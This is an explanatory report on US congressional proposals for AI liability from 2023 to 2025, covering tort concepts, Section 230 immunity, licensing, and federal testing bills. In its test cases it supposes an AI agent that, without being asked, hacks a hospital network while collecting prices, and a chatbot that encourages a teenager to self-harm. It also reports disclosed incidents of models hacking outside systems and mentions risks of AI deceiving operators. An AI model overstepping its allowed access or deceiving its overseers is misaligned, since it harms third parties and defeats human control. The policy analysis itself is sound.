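# Liability provisions in US congressional frameworks for advanced AI, 2023 to 2025

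## What it means for a law to make AI companies liable

Between 2023 and 2025, members of Congress made several proposals to hold artificial intelligence companies legally responsible for harm their systems cause. A company that is liable for a harm must usually compensate the people it injured or pay a penalty to the government. Some of the proposals would have let injured people sue AI companies directly. Others relied on licenses, fines and prison sentences, and one would have protected developers from certain lawsuits if they met conditions. Congress enacted none of the general proposals. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected bills, includes only one enacted law, the narrow TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That law makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, and it gives platforms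 48 hours to remove such images after a notice.

The proposals would have operated alongside existing law. Every state has tort law, which consists of largely judge-made rules on when someone who injures another person must pay for the harm. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that civil cases against AI firms could rest on state tort law or on the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive business practices, as Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The effect of a federal bill therefore depends on how it would expand or limit the claims people can already bring.

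### The parts of a liability law

A lawsuit over an injury starts from a duty that the defendant owed to the injured person. The court needs a standard for deciding whether the defendant breached that duty, such as whether a reasonable company would have acted the same way. The claimant must also show that the breach caused the harm. Whoever sues needs a legal ground, called a cause of action. If injured people can use it themselves, without waiting for the government, it is a private right of action. There must also be a remedy, such as money (damages) or a court order to stop the conduct (an injunction).

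A claim with all of these can still fail. An immunity protects a defendant from a claim that would otherwise succeed, and preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can remove a state claim altogether.

Bills often supply one part of what a lawsuit needs and leave the rest to other law. For example, a higher education bill in the June 2025 Congressional Record would stop colleges from making students sign away a jury trial or accept limits on where they can sue. This would help a student get to court if she believed her college had lied about how many of its graduates find jobs. But the bill doesn't say how truthful a college's advertising must be, create a new claim over false figures, or say how to measure her losses. She would have to rely on other law for these, and would lose if her state's fraud and consumer laws didn't cover what the college did.

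The Senate's *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023) is structured the same way. Section 230 is the 1996 federal provision that protects online services from most liability for content supplied by others. The bill, from Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, would only have waived that protection for claims about generative AI. Hawley told the Senate that parents could go to court on the "same terms as anybody else", according to his office's statement *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). That description is fair, since whether the parents won would have depended on state law, as it does for other plaintiffs.

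The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Democrat Richard Durbin of Illinois introduced with Hawley, is at the other end and has every part in one text. Section 101 requires developers to take reasonable care in designing an AI system and warning about it, and adds a separate claim for defective products. Section 301 allows suits by the US Attorney General, any state attorney general, individuals or their legal representatives, and classes of individuals. They could seek injunctions, damages, restitution and attorney fees, but civil penalties would be available only in cases that the US Attorney General brings. Section 201 voids contract terms that waive AI customers' rights or unreasonably limit liability, roughly as the college bill does for students.

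A bill can also impose heavy duties on AI developers without letting victims enforce them. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* was a U.S. Senate bill whose lead sponsor was Republican Mitt Romney of Utah. It covered frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, which it defined partly by training with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to test these models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks before release and send the results to a new Commerce Department office, which could have prohibited the release. Only the government could have enforced these requirements.

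The words "duty of care" in a bill do not settle who can enforce the duty. In tort law, where the term comes from, a duty of care is the starting point of an injured person's lawsuit. In September 2026 senators were debating a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That power would not by itself give an injured person a right to sue, so the bill would need a separate clause to create one.

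### Negligence, strict liability and recklessness

The standard for breach determines what the two sides argue about at trial. Under negligence, a company is liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. The main evidence is what the company did, such as which tests it ran and how it responded to its engineers' warnings, and how its competitors handled the same risk. A developer that took every precaution a careful company would take is not liable for negligence, even if its product hurt someone.

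Under strict liability, a company can be liable however careful it was. The strict liability clause in the AI LEAD Act applies even where the developer "exercised all possible care". The claimant must still prove that the product was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition and that the defect caused the harm, so the developer is not liable for every injury. Strict liability appeals to claimants because they need not reconstruct what happened inside the company. The usual objection is that a careful developer pays the same as a careless one.

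Other proposals require more than negligence. In September 2026 Hawley announced a bill under which AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious risk, so a developer that carelessly failed to notice a risk could escape liability. Criminal law often requires intent, which is even harder to prove. According to Roll Call, Ohm told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws here, because legislators wrote that standard for human offenders. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

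### Compensation after harm and penalties before it

Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer that released a dangerous system would owe damages only after the system harmed someone. The sponsors expected the prospect of paying damages to make companies careful in advance, and the bill's findings describe product liability as a way of "incentivizing safety". That incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay, because the company would go bankrupt before covering the full amount.

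A law can make AI companies liable for penalties before anyone is injured. The Romney bill provided for fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to comply with any of its requirements, and up to ten years in prison for knowingly deploying a model that the government had prohibited. A developer that ignored the testing rule for 30 days could have owed $30 million even if no one was injured. The bill offered no compensation to people injured by a model, who would have had to rely on state tort law.

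### Federal floors and ceilings

Any federal liability law also has to settle what happens to state law. It can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which bars them from going further. The AI LEAD Act sets a floor. It would displace state law only where the two conflict, and section 304 expressly lets states keep or pass stronger protections. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that the draft senators were negotiating in September 2026 would instead have overridden state AI laws.

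Suppose a state lets people injured by AI systems recover damages without proving carelessness, and Congress then creates a federal negligence claim. If the federal law is a floor, an injured resident can use either claim, but if it is a ceiling, she has only the federal claim and must prove carelessness. A federal liability law with a ceiling can therefore leave some victims worse off than they would be with no federal law. If the law also lets only the government enforce it, they could have no claim at all.

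### How a proposal becomes law, or dies

Several of the proposals were frameworks, which are published outlines of what a law should contain. A framework has no legal force, and Congress cannot vote on it as a bill. The one-page framework that Senator Blumenthal's office published with Senator Hawley in September 2023 called on Congress to "ensure that A.I. companies can be held liable" through both an oversight body and private rights of action. It did not specify a court, standard of care or measure of damages.

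After a member of Congress introduces a bill, it normally goes to the committee responsible for the subject. Most bills go no further. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair chooses which ones to consider, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Referral to a committee is therefore not a sign of support. The more important step is markup, the meeting at which members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and children, passed its markup 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026). The next month it joined the Senate's calendar of bills eligible for debate as number 406, though many bills on that calendar never reach the floor.

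The Senate can skip these steps by unanimous consent, but a single senator can prevent that by objecting. Hawley tried this with the Section 230 bill on December 13, 2023. Ted Cruz of Texas, a fellow Republican, objected and pointed out that no committee had considered the bill, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). Without unanimous consent, ending debate usually takes three-fifths of the Senate, or 60 votes, and the Senate often needs the same 60 just to take up a bill, so 41 senators can block most legislation. The House and Senate must then agree on the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto by two-thirds in each chamber.

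A bill must pass within the two-year Congress in which it is introduced. If it is still pending when that Congress ends, it expires, and its sponsor must start again with a new bill number. Romney introduced his bill on December 19, 2024, 15 days before the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### Three test cases

Three invented cases, each close to something that has happened or that lawmakers have worried about, make it easier to compare the proposals.

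In **Case A**, a 15-year-old confides in a companion chatbot for several months. The chatbot encourages him to hurt himself, and he does. One company trained the underlying model and another runs the app. The findings in the AI LEAD Act refer to multiple teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them, and *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports on a Colorado girl who began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. That sequence does not by itself establish that a chatbot caused her death, and the family would have to prove causation in a lawsuit. Case A also raises the questions of whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own words and which of the two companies should pay.

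**Case B: criminal misuse.** A man uses a frontier model to solve technical problems that had kept him from building a biological weapon, then releases the weapon. The Romney bill's findings describe this kind of danger, warning that terrorists could one day use advanced models to cause widespread harm. The developer will argue that the man, not its model, caused the deaths. He probably cannot pay the damages, and they may exceed what the developer can pay too, which is the best argument for rules that apply before a model is released.

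**Case C: the agent and the hospital.** A business tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, to collect prices for medical supplies. Without being asked to, the agent breaks into a hospital's network to get them, and the emergency room's computers go down. At the September 2026 hearing, Hawley used the example of a product that crashes a hospital emergency room. AI firms had already disclosed several incidents in which their frontier models hacked outside systems. Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy of Connecticut then introduced a bill to make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A week later, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for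 third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The hospital in Case C is such a third party, with no contract with the developer. The AI LEAD Act's strict liability clause does not require one, but the hospital may still not be able to sue. Although the bill defines "person" to include corporations, section 301 gives the right to sue to an "individual" or a class of individuals. A court could read that to let injured patients sue but not the hospital company. However, the heading of section 101 refers to harm to a "business or consumer", which suggests a wider reading.

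### The proposals and where they stood

The table covers the framework and a selection of bills from 2023 to 2025. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the Section 230 bill as dead. wtfvote.us' *GUARD Act* records that bill's placement on the calendar as its latest step. Three of the bills had not moved since their first referral, which is the latest action shown by each of wtfvote.us' *RISE Act of 2025*, BillTrack50, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2026, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Entries from Steptoe are current as of May 4, 2026.

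| Proposal | Number | Lead sponsor | Type of liability | Last formal action | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | S. 1993 (118th Congress) | Hawley | Removes an immunity; no new claim | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, June 14, 2023; died January 3, 2025 | LegiScan |
| Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act | None | Blumenthal and Hawley | Licensing, public enforcement and private rights of action | None; a framework, published September 2023 | Senator Blumenthal's office |
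| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | S. 5616 (118th) | Romney | Public enforcement: release bans, fines, prison | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, December 19, 2024; died January 3, 2025 | U.S. Senate |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | S. 146 (119th) | Cruz | Criminal liability for publishers of images; removal duty for platforms | Became law, May 19, 2025 | Steptoe |
| NO FAKES Act | S. 1367 (119th) | Coons | Property rights in a person's voice and likeness | Introduced, 2025 | Steptoe |
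| DEFIANCE Act | S. 1837 (119th) | Durbin | Private right of action over sexual deepfakes | Passed Senate, January 13, 2026 | Steptoe |
| RISE Act | S. 2081 (119th) | Lummis | Safe harbor: conditional immunity for developers | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, June 12, 2025 | wtfvote.us |
| AI LEAD Act | S. 2937 (119th) | Durbin | Negligence and strict product liability; private and public enforcement | Referred to Senate Judiciary Committee, September 29, 2025 | BillTrack50 |
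| AI Risk Evaluation Act | S. 2938 (119th) | Hawley | Federal testing program for advanced AI | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, September 29, 2025 | Legisletter |
| GUARD Act | S. 3062 (119th) | Hawley | Age checks and disclosure duties for chatbots | Reported by Senate Judiciary Committee, May 11, 2026; placed on Senate calendar | wtfvote.us |
| AI Civil Rights Act | S. 3308 (119th) | Markey | Private right of action over algorithmic discrimination and other violations | Introduced, 2025 | Steptoe |

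## Licensing combined with lawsuits: the Hawley–Blumenthal framework

In 2023 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a license from a new oversight body, while still letting people sue them over harm their systems caused. Hawley outlined the idea in June, and it became a joint framework in September. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that kept the framework's testing provisions but left out the provisions for lawsuits.

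### From Hawley's outline to the joint framework

Hawley circulated an outline of five principles to his colleagues, according to Axios' *Senator Hawley enters the AI chat*. One would let individuals sue companies over harm from AI models, and another would require a license to create generative AI models. The remaining three dealt with personal data, children and China.

Hawley told Axios that individuals needed "real power" because corporations and governments would probably control the technology. He also wanted Congress to act before the industry could organize against new rules. Social media bills with a private right of action had failed after heavy lobbying, and he expected AI companies to "circle the wagons" in the same way.

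The framework followed three months later, on September 7, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals. At the time, Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licensing for advanced models at the subcommittee's September 12 hearing on AI legislation. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted news reports that the framework was expected to become the basis of a bill, but no bill followed that included both a license and a general right to sue.

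### What a license would have required

The license requirement covered companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. This was narrower than Hawley's outline, which would have applied to generative AI models in general.

A company in either group would have registered information about its models with the oversight body and maintained programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The framework does not define these programs, but Case C illustrates what they would usually involve. The developer's risk managers would have listed unauthorized hacking as something its agent might do, and its testers would have checked whether the agent broke into networks when it could not find prices legitimately. Data governance would have covered where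 the training data came from and who could use it. After the emergency room's computers went down, the developer would have had to report the incident.

Read literally, these conditions concern whether a company has the programs, not how its models perform. A developer could test a model, find it dangerous and still meet the condition that it maintain a testing program. A bill would have needed rules for refusing a license because of bad results and for withdrawing one after a model's release. CSET noted that the government would first have to define the safety, responsibility and harm it wanted licensed companies to address.

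The oversight body could have audited companies seeking licenses and worked with other enforcers. The senators also suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the same rules. A state could then have brought its own case if the body was slow to act.

### The right to sue and what it left open

Under the paragraph on accountability, both the oversight body and injured people could bring cases against an AI company whose products invaded someone's privacy, violated civil rights or caused other "cognizable harms". Where existing law falls short, the senators wanted Congress to ensure that "enforcers and victims" can go to court, partly by clarifying that Section 230 does not apply to AI. They also wanted direct bans on some harms, including sexual deepfakes of real people and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

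A cognizable harm is one that a court will accept as grounds for a claim. The boy's injuries in Case A would qualify. Courts are much more reluctant to accept negligence claims for purely financial losses, or for distress without physical injury. If "cognizable" covers only harms that courts already accept, the phrase adds few new kinds. If the senators meant to include more, a bill would have had to list the additional harms.

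The word "victims" is broad enough to include the hospital company in Case C, which might not be able to sue under the AI LEAD Act. But to decide the hospital's case, or either of the others, a court would have needed answers to questions that the framework leaves open:

- Fault: The paragraph does not mention carelessness, so a bill could have followed it with either strict liability or negligence. Under negligence, the hospital would have to show what a reasonable developer would have done to stop the agent.
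- Causation: In Case B a criminal's deliberate act comes between the model and the deaths. The framework has no rule on whether such an act ends the developer's responsibility.
- Damages: It sets no minimum, maximum or method of calculation. This is a particular problem for privacy claims, where the loss is hard to price. Some privacy laws therefore fix a sum for each violation, and without one a claimant could win and receive very little.
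- Defendant: "A.I. companies" could mean the company that trained the model in Case A, the company that runs the app, or both. There is no rule for dividing the bill between them.

The framework also leaves open how much a license would protect a company in a later lawsuit. Courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations as evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive proof. Congress can give government approval a stronger effect. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law barred state injury claims over a heart catheter because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device through its most demanding review. An AI license with that effect would have barred many of the lawsuits that the accountability paragraph was meant to allow. The senators proposed licenses and private lawsuits together, so they probably did not intend this, but a bill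 would have had to rule it out.

### The argument for using both

The framework is a list of policies and does not explain why Congress should combine them. The case for doing so can be set out in five premises:

1. The threat of damages is too weak to prevent harms as large as those in Case B, which the developer could never pay for in full. Someone has to check the model before release.
2. A check before release will miss some dangers. The harm in Case A developed over months of conversation with one boy, which a test lasting a few days might not reproduce.
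3. A license does not compensate anyone. If the boy's family needs money for his treatment, they need a claim of their own.
4. Each method can work where the other fails. Courts can still hear cases if the oversight body becomes lax, and the body can act when victims lack the money or evidence to sue.
5. Licensing produces evidence. Test results and incident reports can show what a developer knew before someone was hurt.

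If all five premises hold, combining licensing with lawsuits gives more protection than either alone. The first premise is strongest for rare catastrophes. It does little to justify licensing a company that could pay for the damage from its worst plausible failure.

The fourth premise depends on licensing and lawsuits having different weaknesses. If the oversight body and the courts both relied on the developer's own tests, both could miss a danger that those tests failed to detect. The framework would partly address this by giving independent researchers access to the data they need to evaluate models. It would also create a public database of serious incidents, which supports the fifth premise by giving victims evidence they would otherwise have to obtain from the company.

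### Capture, small firms and innovation

One objection to licensing is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the agency that is supposed to oversee it. Large AI companies could press for license conditions that they can meet and new competitors cannot. This worry was natural in 2023 because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed licensing for powerful models when he testified to the subcommittee that May. His support could reflect concern about safety, an interest in keeping competitors out, or both.

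To limit industry influence over the oversight body, the framework proposed "strong conflict of interest rules" for the body's personnel. These would address the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates. For example, they could stop an official from deciding on a license for a company that had offered her a job. They would not stop companies from lobbying Congress over the license conditions, or end the body's dependence on them for technical knowledge. Private lawsuits are a better safeguard against this influence because a judge can hear a case without the oversight body's permission. Hawley was still worried about industry influence in September 2026, when he complained that AI executives "want to write all the regulations", according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

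Licensing would also be costly for small firms, even with an honest regulator, because much of the cost of a testing or reporting program is the same whatever the company's size. If the four programs cost $2 million a year, that would be 20% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 million, but 0.002% for one with sales of $100 billion. The framework had no exemption for small companies. Few of them could train a model like GPT-4, but a small business that developed facial recognition software would also have needed a license.

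Opponents also argue that regulation slows innovation. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", according to Solender, and Republican Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa warned against falling behind China, as Roll Call reported. They were responding to that year's proposals, but the objection applies more strongly to the 2023 framework. Under a licensing system, a company cannot release its product while it waits for a decision, and the framework set no deadline for one. Lawsuits do not impose this wait, but they can still discourage a release if a company cannot estimate what it might owe, and a term as open as "cognizable harms" would make that difficult.

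### The 2025 bill: testing without a right to sue

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would create a Department of Energy testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of covered systems, but it would take effect only if a congressional resolution approving it became law.

Developers of these systems would have to participate in the program and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behavior). A developer that had not complied could not release the system, even as open-source software. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, whereas $1 million a day was the maximum in the Romney bill.

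The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. The program would offer classified tests to estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", such as loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and attempts by a system to deceive its operators. The testers would include red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses and would have skills comparable to those of sophisticated criminals or hostile states. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks the testers found.

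The bill requires only that a developer participate in testing and supply information, not that its model pass. A developer could comply, receive an alarming report and still release the model. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* described the bill as prohibiting deployment until a model meets required safety criteria, but the text contains no such condition. Hawley described a similarly limited purpose when he introduced the bill, saying in a press release that Nextgov/FCW quoted that testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks".

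Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become active regulation. "Certainly" is too strong, because any new powers would need another act of Congress. However, the bill would require the secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements, within 360 days of enactment and to update it every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The review also noted that the bill provides no new funding, which could make it hard for the department to recruit expert testers.

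The table compares the framework with the bill.

| Subject | Framework, September 2023 | Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Who oversees them | Independent oversight body | Department of Energy |
| License | Required | A subject for recommendations to Congress |
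| Testing before release | A condition of the license | Required participation in a federal program |
| Risk management program | Required | Not required; the department recommends safety measures |
| Incident reporting | Required, with a public database | No standing duty; information on request |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Yes | None |
| State attorneys general | Possible enforcers | No role |
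| Private right of action | Yes | None |

The bill therefore kept the framework's testing before release and strengthened it, since the government would run its own program. The compute threshold also addresses much of the objection about small firms, because training a model above it is extremely expensive. But the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system, so a small company that adapted someone else's frontier model might still have to participate.

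The bill drops the private claim and creates no other cause of action. Its only penalty is the fine, and it neither sets a standard of care nor mentions Section 230. It leaves state tort law in place, so the hospital in Case C could still sue under it. If the department had warned the developer in a report that its agent broke into networks, that report would be strong evidence of negligence. But the testing is classified and the bill gives victims no right to see the results, so the hospital might never obtain the report.

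Hawley continued to support lawsuits in 2025. On the day he introduced the testing bill, he and Durbin also introduced the AI LEAD Act. He and Blumenthal had introduced a bill on personal data that July. With testing and liability in separate bills, Congress could pass one without the other. The bills also went to different committees, the AI LEAD Act to Judiciary and the testing bill to Commerce, although Hawley had told Axios in 2023 that any AI legislation would have to go through Judiciary. Neither bill settles how the government's test results should affect a developer's liability.

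### The push for a vote in September 2026

In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on the testing bill. They cited recent cases in which swarms of AI agents had hacked public websites, and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender. Hawley made a more modest case in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He said the administration was already doing some testing informally and he wanted to make sure it continued.

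The leaders did not schedule a vote. Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves and signaled the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November elections. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was working on a different AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, as was Cruz. Cruz had blocked Hawley's Section 230 bill in 2023 and now chaired the Commerce Committee, where the testing bill was pending.

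Even the bill that Thune and Cruz preferred made little progress. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that Cruz said the negotiators had no bipartisan agreement and any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. The next day, at a hearing on rogue AI agents, Blumenthal urged senators to support the testing bill. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, concentrated on liability.

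On October 1 Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill on hacking by AI agents. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). This is close to a negligence standard, which the 2023 framework lacked, but it covers only hacking. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases. Ohm had suggested at the hearing that Congress also amend the hacking law to let consumers sue developers and deployers for losses from cyberattacks by AI agents, LaCasse reported.

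## Immunity: whether Section 230 protects AI developers

A right to sue an AI company is of little use if the company can defeat the claim under Section 230. The Hawley–Blumenthal framework asked Congress to clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI, and the two senators had already introduced a bill to do so in June 2023. At the time, it was uncertain whether Section 230 protected AI companies at all. Court decisions since then have made immunity look unlikely for text that a chatbot composes itself, but it is more plausible when an AI system passes on or recommends what other people have written.

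### What a defendant has to show

Section 230(c)(1) bars courts from treating the provider or user of an interactive computer service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A company that relies on it must therefore show that it provides or uses such a service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from another source.

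Most AI companies run an interactive computer service. Section 230's text in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, defines the term broadly as a service that gives multiple users access to a server, as any chatbot app does. A developer that only releases a model's weights for people to run on their own computers may fall outside the definition.

Whether a claim treats the company as a publisher depends on the alleged wrong. A libel claim treats it as one because the alleged wrong is publishing a false statement, but a claim that a company designed its app to make children use it compulsively may not. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Meta's Section 230 defense against such a claim about Instagram, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*.

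The hardest issue for generative AI is whether someone else provided the information. The law defines an "information content provider" as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, so a company can lose its immunity by sharing in that work. Many courts ask whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this test with a Ninth Circuit case about Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates. The court denied the site immunity for search and email systems that limited listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. It allowed immunity for a blank box in which users described the roommate they wanted, even if they wrote something discriminatory, because it regarded the box as a neutral tool.

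### Whether a chatbot writes its own answers

The argument against immunity is that a chatbot composes sentences nobody has written before. Former Representative Chris Cox, a California Republican who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that a company is immune only if it did not contribute to creating the content, and that the law would not protect ChatGPT's output, Reason reported. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point that year, in a remark during a Supreme Court argument and not in a ruling. The statute covers software that helps to "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and Gorsuch said that AI that generates poetry and polemics goes beyond this, according to GZERO Media.

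Immunity would also leave people harmed by chatbots with less recourse than people harmed on social media. A person libeled on Facebook can still sue whoever wrote the post, but if a chatbot invents the libel, there may be no other writer to sue.

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, made the counterargument in March 2023 that ChatGPT is "entirely driven by third-party input", because it responds to a user's prompt by drawing on text that other people wrote. A model also predicts the next word in the same way whether or not the result is lawful, which makes it resemble a neutral tool. Autocomplete also works by prediction, and two federal trial courts have held that search engines are immune for the search terms it suggests.

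An obstacle to this argument is that Section 230 does not protect a company that is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the content. Suppose a user asks for a short biography of a radio host and the chatbot falsely adds that he embezzled money. The model supplied the libel, even though the user chose the subject. The company would have a much stronger defense if the user had written the accusation and asked the chatbot only to correct the grammar.

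Companies can also argue that a chatbot is quoting or retrieving other people's text. A federal appeals court held that Google was immune for a misleading search result because it had only made small automated edits to the text, such as removing spaces. A chatbot that accurately quotes a web page is in a similar position, but one that introduces a mistake in a summary is not. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) compares AI answers with a Fourth Circuit case in which the court denied immunity to a company whose processing of public records had allegedly made them inaccurate. Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, carried a related argument that a company cannot say its chatbot merely remixed its training data if the false statement did not exist anywhere before.

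### Applying the test to Case A

If the model in Case A generated the words that encouraged the boy to hurt himself, the companies probably have no immunity, even though his messages prompted them. They could have immunity if the chatbot had instead shown him a passage from a self-harm forum word for word, because the forum's user would then be the source and the chatbot would have worked like a search engine. The family could still bring claims that do not depend on any particular message, for example that the app had no age check and gave no crisis warning during months of conversation.

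The company that runs the app could argue that the words came from the developer's model and therefore from "another" provider. That argument would be weak if the app company had written the chatbot's personality or trained the model further for companionship. The developer could respond by blaming the app company's instructions. But two companies can each be responsible "in part" for the same sentence, in which case neither is immune.

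### What courts had decided by 2026

At the end of 2023, no court had decided how Section 230 applied to the new generative AI products, and AI companies then avoided asking for a ruling. OpenAI did not invoke Section 230 in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host's libel suit that it won in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* attributes that choice to the risk of an unfavorable precedent. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, had not raised Section 230 either in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a source told Fortune (2025). This suggests the company doubted the defense would work, though it may have had tactical reasons. The judge in *Garcia* let the family's claims proceed on the theory that the defendants plausibly owed the boy a duty of care, according to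 the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal district court in Northern California issued two rulings on the same day that came closer to answering whether Section 230 protects AI developers. Both cases concerned investment scams that criminals had advertised on Facebook and Instagram. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims alleged that Meta's generative AI tools had generated some of the fraudulent text and images, and Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that if scammers asked for an ad promising huge returns and the tool added its own false sales pitch, that language "was all Meta" (quoted in Baran, Kim and Halberstadter). In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the victims complained only that Meta's algorithms had shown the scammers' ads to more people, and Seeborg held that Meta was immune.

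Baran and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Katten, think the reasoning in *Suddeth* should have protected Meta in *Bouck* too, because a generative tool works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. But the *Bouck* tool allegedly wrote the false statements, which the algorithms in *Suddeth* did not do, and that difference matters more than the tool's neutrality.

*Bouck* has limited authority because Seeborg assumed the victims' allegations were true and other courts need not follow him. In June he dismissed the case under a 1998 federal law that bars many state-law class actions over false statements about securities. The victims' argument that Meta had helped write the ads brought their case within that law. Eric Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) describes this as a familiar pattern in which claimants defeat a Section 230 defense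 and then lose anyway.

Other decisions leave much open:

- In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the same district court held that a platform does not lose immunity by using generative AI to moderate posts.
- In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit denied immunity for an algorithm that recommended a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. Other appeals courts have protected recommendations.
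- In July 2026 a judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a libel suit over statements by Google's AI, but left its most novel issues undecided, Claims Journal (2026) reported.

Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026) still described immunity for generative AI output as a question courts had yet to resolve.

The same month, the Ninth Circuit made the protection less useful to companies that have it. Judge Nguyen's opinion in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) dismissed Meta's immediate appeals against rulings denying it immunity, treating Section 230 as a defense to liability rather than a right to avoid being sued. A company that loses the argument at the start of a case may therefore have to go through a trial before appealing. A post in Masnick and Beadon's *section 230*, a collection of articles from the technology site Techdirt, criticized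 the decision and argued that the law's main benefit had been ending weak cases early.

### What the 2023 bill would have changed

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, formally titled *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* for claims related to generative AI, had two operative parts, a new exception and a definition.

The exception provided that "nothing in this section" would limit certain claims, a form copied from the 2018 exception for sex trafficking. The AI bill covered "any claim" under federal or state law, whereas the 2018 exception names particular offenses. The bill also covered criminal charges. Section 230 already exempts federal prosecutions, so in practice this would have permitted more state prosecutions.

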